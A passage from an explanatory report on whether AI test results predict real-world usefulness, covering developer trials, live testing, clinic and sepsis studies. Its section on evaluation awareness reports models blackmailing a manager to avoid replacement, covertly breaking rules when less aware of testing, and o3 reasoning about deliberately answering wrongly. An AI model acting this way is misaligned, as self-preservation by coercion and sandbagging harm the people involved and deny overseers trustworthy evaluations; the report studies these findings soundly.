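In a later round, METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also been in the first trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate is 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

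The trial had become hard to run because people no longer wanted to work without AI. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that the new round covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and that 30% to 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of it for this reason. For example, if AI halved the time for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and made no difference to the other 60, it would save 20% overall. If developers withheld 20 of those 40 tasks, the trial would find a saving of only 12.5%.

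Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. METR adds that its data are very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The original 19% slowdown is therefore a sound result for early-2025 tools but a poor guide to current ones.

METR (2026) also surveyed people about AI use. It calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, since they are cheap but people find it hard to answer complicated questions about quantities. Records of AI use in ordinary work cover far more tasks than any trial. But they rarely show what AI caused, because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't, and the tasks they choose it for differ from other tasks.

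### Replaying real requests and comparing live versions

Companies with a working product can make their tests more like real use in two ways, without outside researchers. The first is to replay real requests. The insurer takes a random sample of last month's requests, removes personal details, and sends them to a new version of its assistant with every outgoing action switched off. Specialists then compare the new answers with the old ones without knowing which is which. The sample has the real mix of topics, spelling mistakes and missing facts, so the insurer doesn't have to guess what customers ask.

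Replay works best for single questions. In a longer conversation, the customer's second message responded to the old assistant's first reply, and may make no sense after a different reply. The insurer can replay each conversation up to one of the customer's messages and compare only the two assistants' next replies. That tests the new assistant's reply in a realistic context, but doesn't show how the conversation would have continued. Replay also can't show what customers would do after the conversation.

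The second method, a randomised trial often called an A/B test, compares two versions of the product on live users. The insurer assigns each customer at random to the current version or the new one and measures an outcome, such as whether the customer phones with the same question within a week. The insurer should assign versions by customer rather than by conversation, since a customer who gets both versions would make their effects harder to separate.

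Live comparisons need many users. Suppose 10% of customers now phone within a week and the insurer hopes to reduce this to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, it needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

customers in each group. A rare harm, such as a data leak, could easily escape notice at this scale, and the customers who suffer it are real. The insurer should therefore start with a small share of customers and decide beforehand which results would stop the test.

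The outcome can also be hard to interpret, because fewer phone calls could mean that the assistant solved more problems or that it gave wrong answers so confidently that nobody checked. Marking a random sample of conversations from each group would help to show which happened. The two groups can affect each other too. If the new version hands too many questions to staff, customers in both groups will wait longer, and the comparison will understate the harm.

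### Clinics in Kenya

Some studies test AI in working clinics, where the user is trained and the tool fits the job. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that checks the notes of a visit and warns of possible mistakes, while others worked without it. Independent doctors reviewed the records of a sample of visits.

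The clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative figures, so a 16% reduction would take 25 errors in 100 visits down to 21. The researchers attributed the result partly to fitting the tool into the clinicians' routine and encouraging them to use it.

The reviewers judged care from records, and better notes can make care look better than it was. How patients said they felt afterwards didn't differ significantly between the groups. Staff of OpenAI, which makes the model, took part in the study. Penda and the health non-profit PATH planned a randomised trial focused on patients' outcomes, which would give stronger evidence of benefit than reviewers' opinions of the notes.

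GPT-4o was also one of the models that failed to help the public in the Oxford trial. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other. In Nairobi, a clinician had examined the patient and written the notes, and the tool only had to point out problems, whereas members of the public in the Oxford trial had to decide what to mention and which suggestion to believe. An exam score for GPT-4o would be the same for both uses.

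### A sepsis warning system in hospitals

The software company Epic sold an older kind of AI, a statistical model that warned hospital staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

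*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold studied, the model raised an alarm for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the alarms were for patients who had sepsis, so staff would have needed to examine about eight people to find one case.

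The results come from one hospital and may not hold at others, and the researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic. The difference in definitions is a reason to test locally, because a hospital needs to know how well a system predicts what its own doctors would treat. Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) retested the original model at Michigan and found a problem that even a good local AUC could hide. The model did about as well as a coin toss when the study counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspected infection. Part of its apparent accuracy came from information such as test orders, which existed only because a doctor already suspected something. Evaluations of newer systems could repeat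 this mistake, for example if the insurer tested its assistant's ability to spot urgent claims using records that staff had already labelled "priority".

### When a system recognises a test

All these comparisons assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested, can make that assumption false. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which models had to say whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

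Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes its behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put models in an invented company where they could blackmail a manager to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the manager in 55.1% of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test. This is a correlation, so something else about the runs could explain part of the difference. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, provides causal evidence. The researchers varied how aware models were of being tested, and the models covertly broke rules more often when they were less aware.

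A model's awareness that it is being tested can also lower its score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that good results on physics questions would count against it, and that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, o3 considered underperforming but answered honestly. These few examples don't show how common this is.

These experiments used models from 2025 in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, so their percentages don't apply to an insurance assistant. There is also little reason to think that recognising a test would make a model much better at explaining a clause. The effect should matter more when a test measures a system's behaviour rather than its ability, for example by checking whether it admits a mistake. A model can also mistake real use for a test. In the July 2026 hacking incidents, Anthropic's models may have treated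 real websites as part of a simulation.

The insurer could check whether the assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test by sending 200 requests in two forms, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called "Test User 14", and one that looks like ordinary traffic. If the assistant follows the rules more often in the first form, its scores from staged tests are probably too high. If it behaves the same in both, the insurer learns only that these signs make no difference, since the model may have recognised both as tests. Replaying real requests also helps, because they contain few of the clues that staff leave when they invent a customer.

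### Where the studies agree and clash

METR's merge review, the Oxford trial and the first check of the sepsis model all found worse results than the original tests suggested. This doesn't prove that tests nearly always overstate usefulness, because researchers tend to study cases where they suspect a problem, and a finding that a benchmark predicted results in use accurately attracts less attention. The gaps also vary too much to provide a standard correction for test scores. The gap was 24 points in the merge review and around 60 for naming a medical condition in the Oxford trial, and the two figures measure different things.

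Tests can also understate what a system can do, for example by giving it a small token budget. AISI found that raising the limits on computing power also changes how fast the best models appear to be improving. Kirgis and colleagues report that supplying missing tools often raises an agent's performance by more than 10%. These results compare one test with a better one, so they show that an agent can do more but don't show that users will benefit. METR's merge review may also understate what agents can do, because they couldn't revise their work after a rejection as they could in a real project.

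The studies' results differ most on whether people do better when they work with AI. Medical students and the Nairobi clinicians did better with it, while members of the public did no better and experienced developers were slower at first. Expertise alone doesn't explain the difference, since the developers were experts. They already knew their projects well, so they may have had less to gain than students facing a rare disease. This explanation is a guess, because no study has given experts and beginners the same tool and the same tasks in all these fields.

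The results also differ in how well they apply to products on sale in December 2026:

| Study | Systems in use at the time | How current the numbers are |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own tasks | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and others | Current |
| METR's later developer round | Tools from late 2025 | About a year old |
| METR's merge review | Models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Superseded |
| METR's first developer trial | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | Superseded |
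| Oxford medical trial | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Superseded |
| Penda Health | GPT-4o | Superseded |
| First sepsis validation | Epic's original model | Replaced by a revised version |

Newer models could change the size of any of these effects, and perhaps the direction of some, but the causes are likely to last longer. Customers will still leave out facts, and automatic tests will still miss qualities that their designers didn't think to check. Epoch's results are the most current, but they cover only one organisation's work and measure the quality of the models' output, not what happened when someone relied on it.
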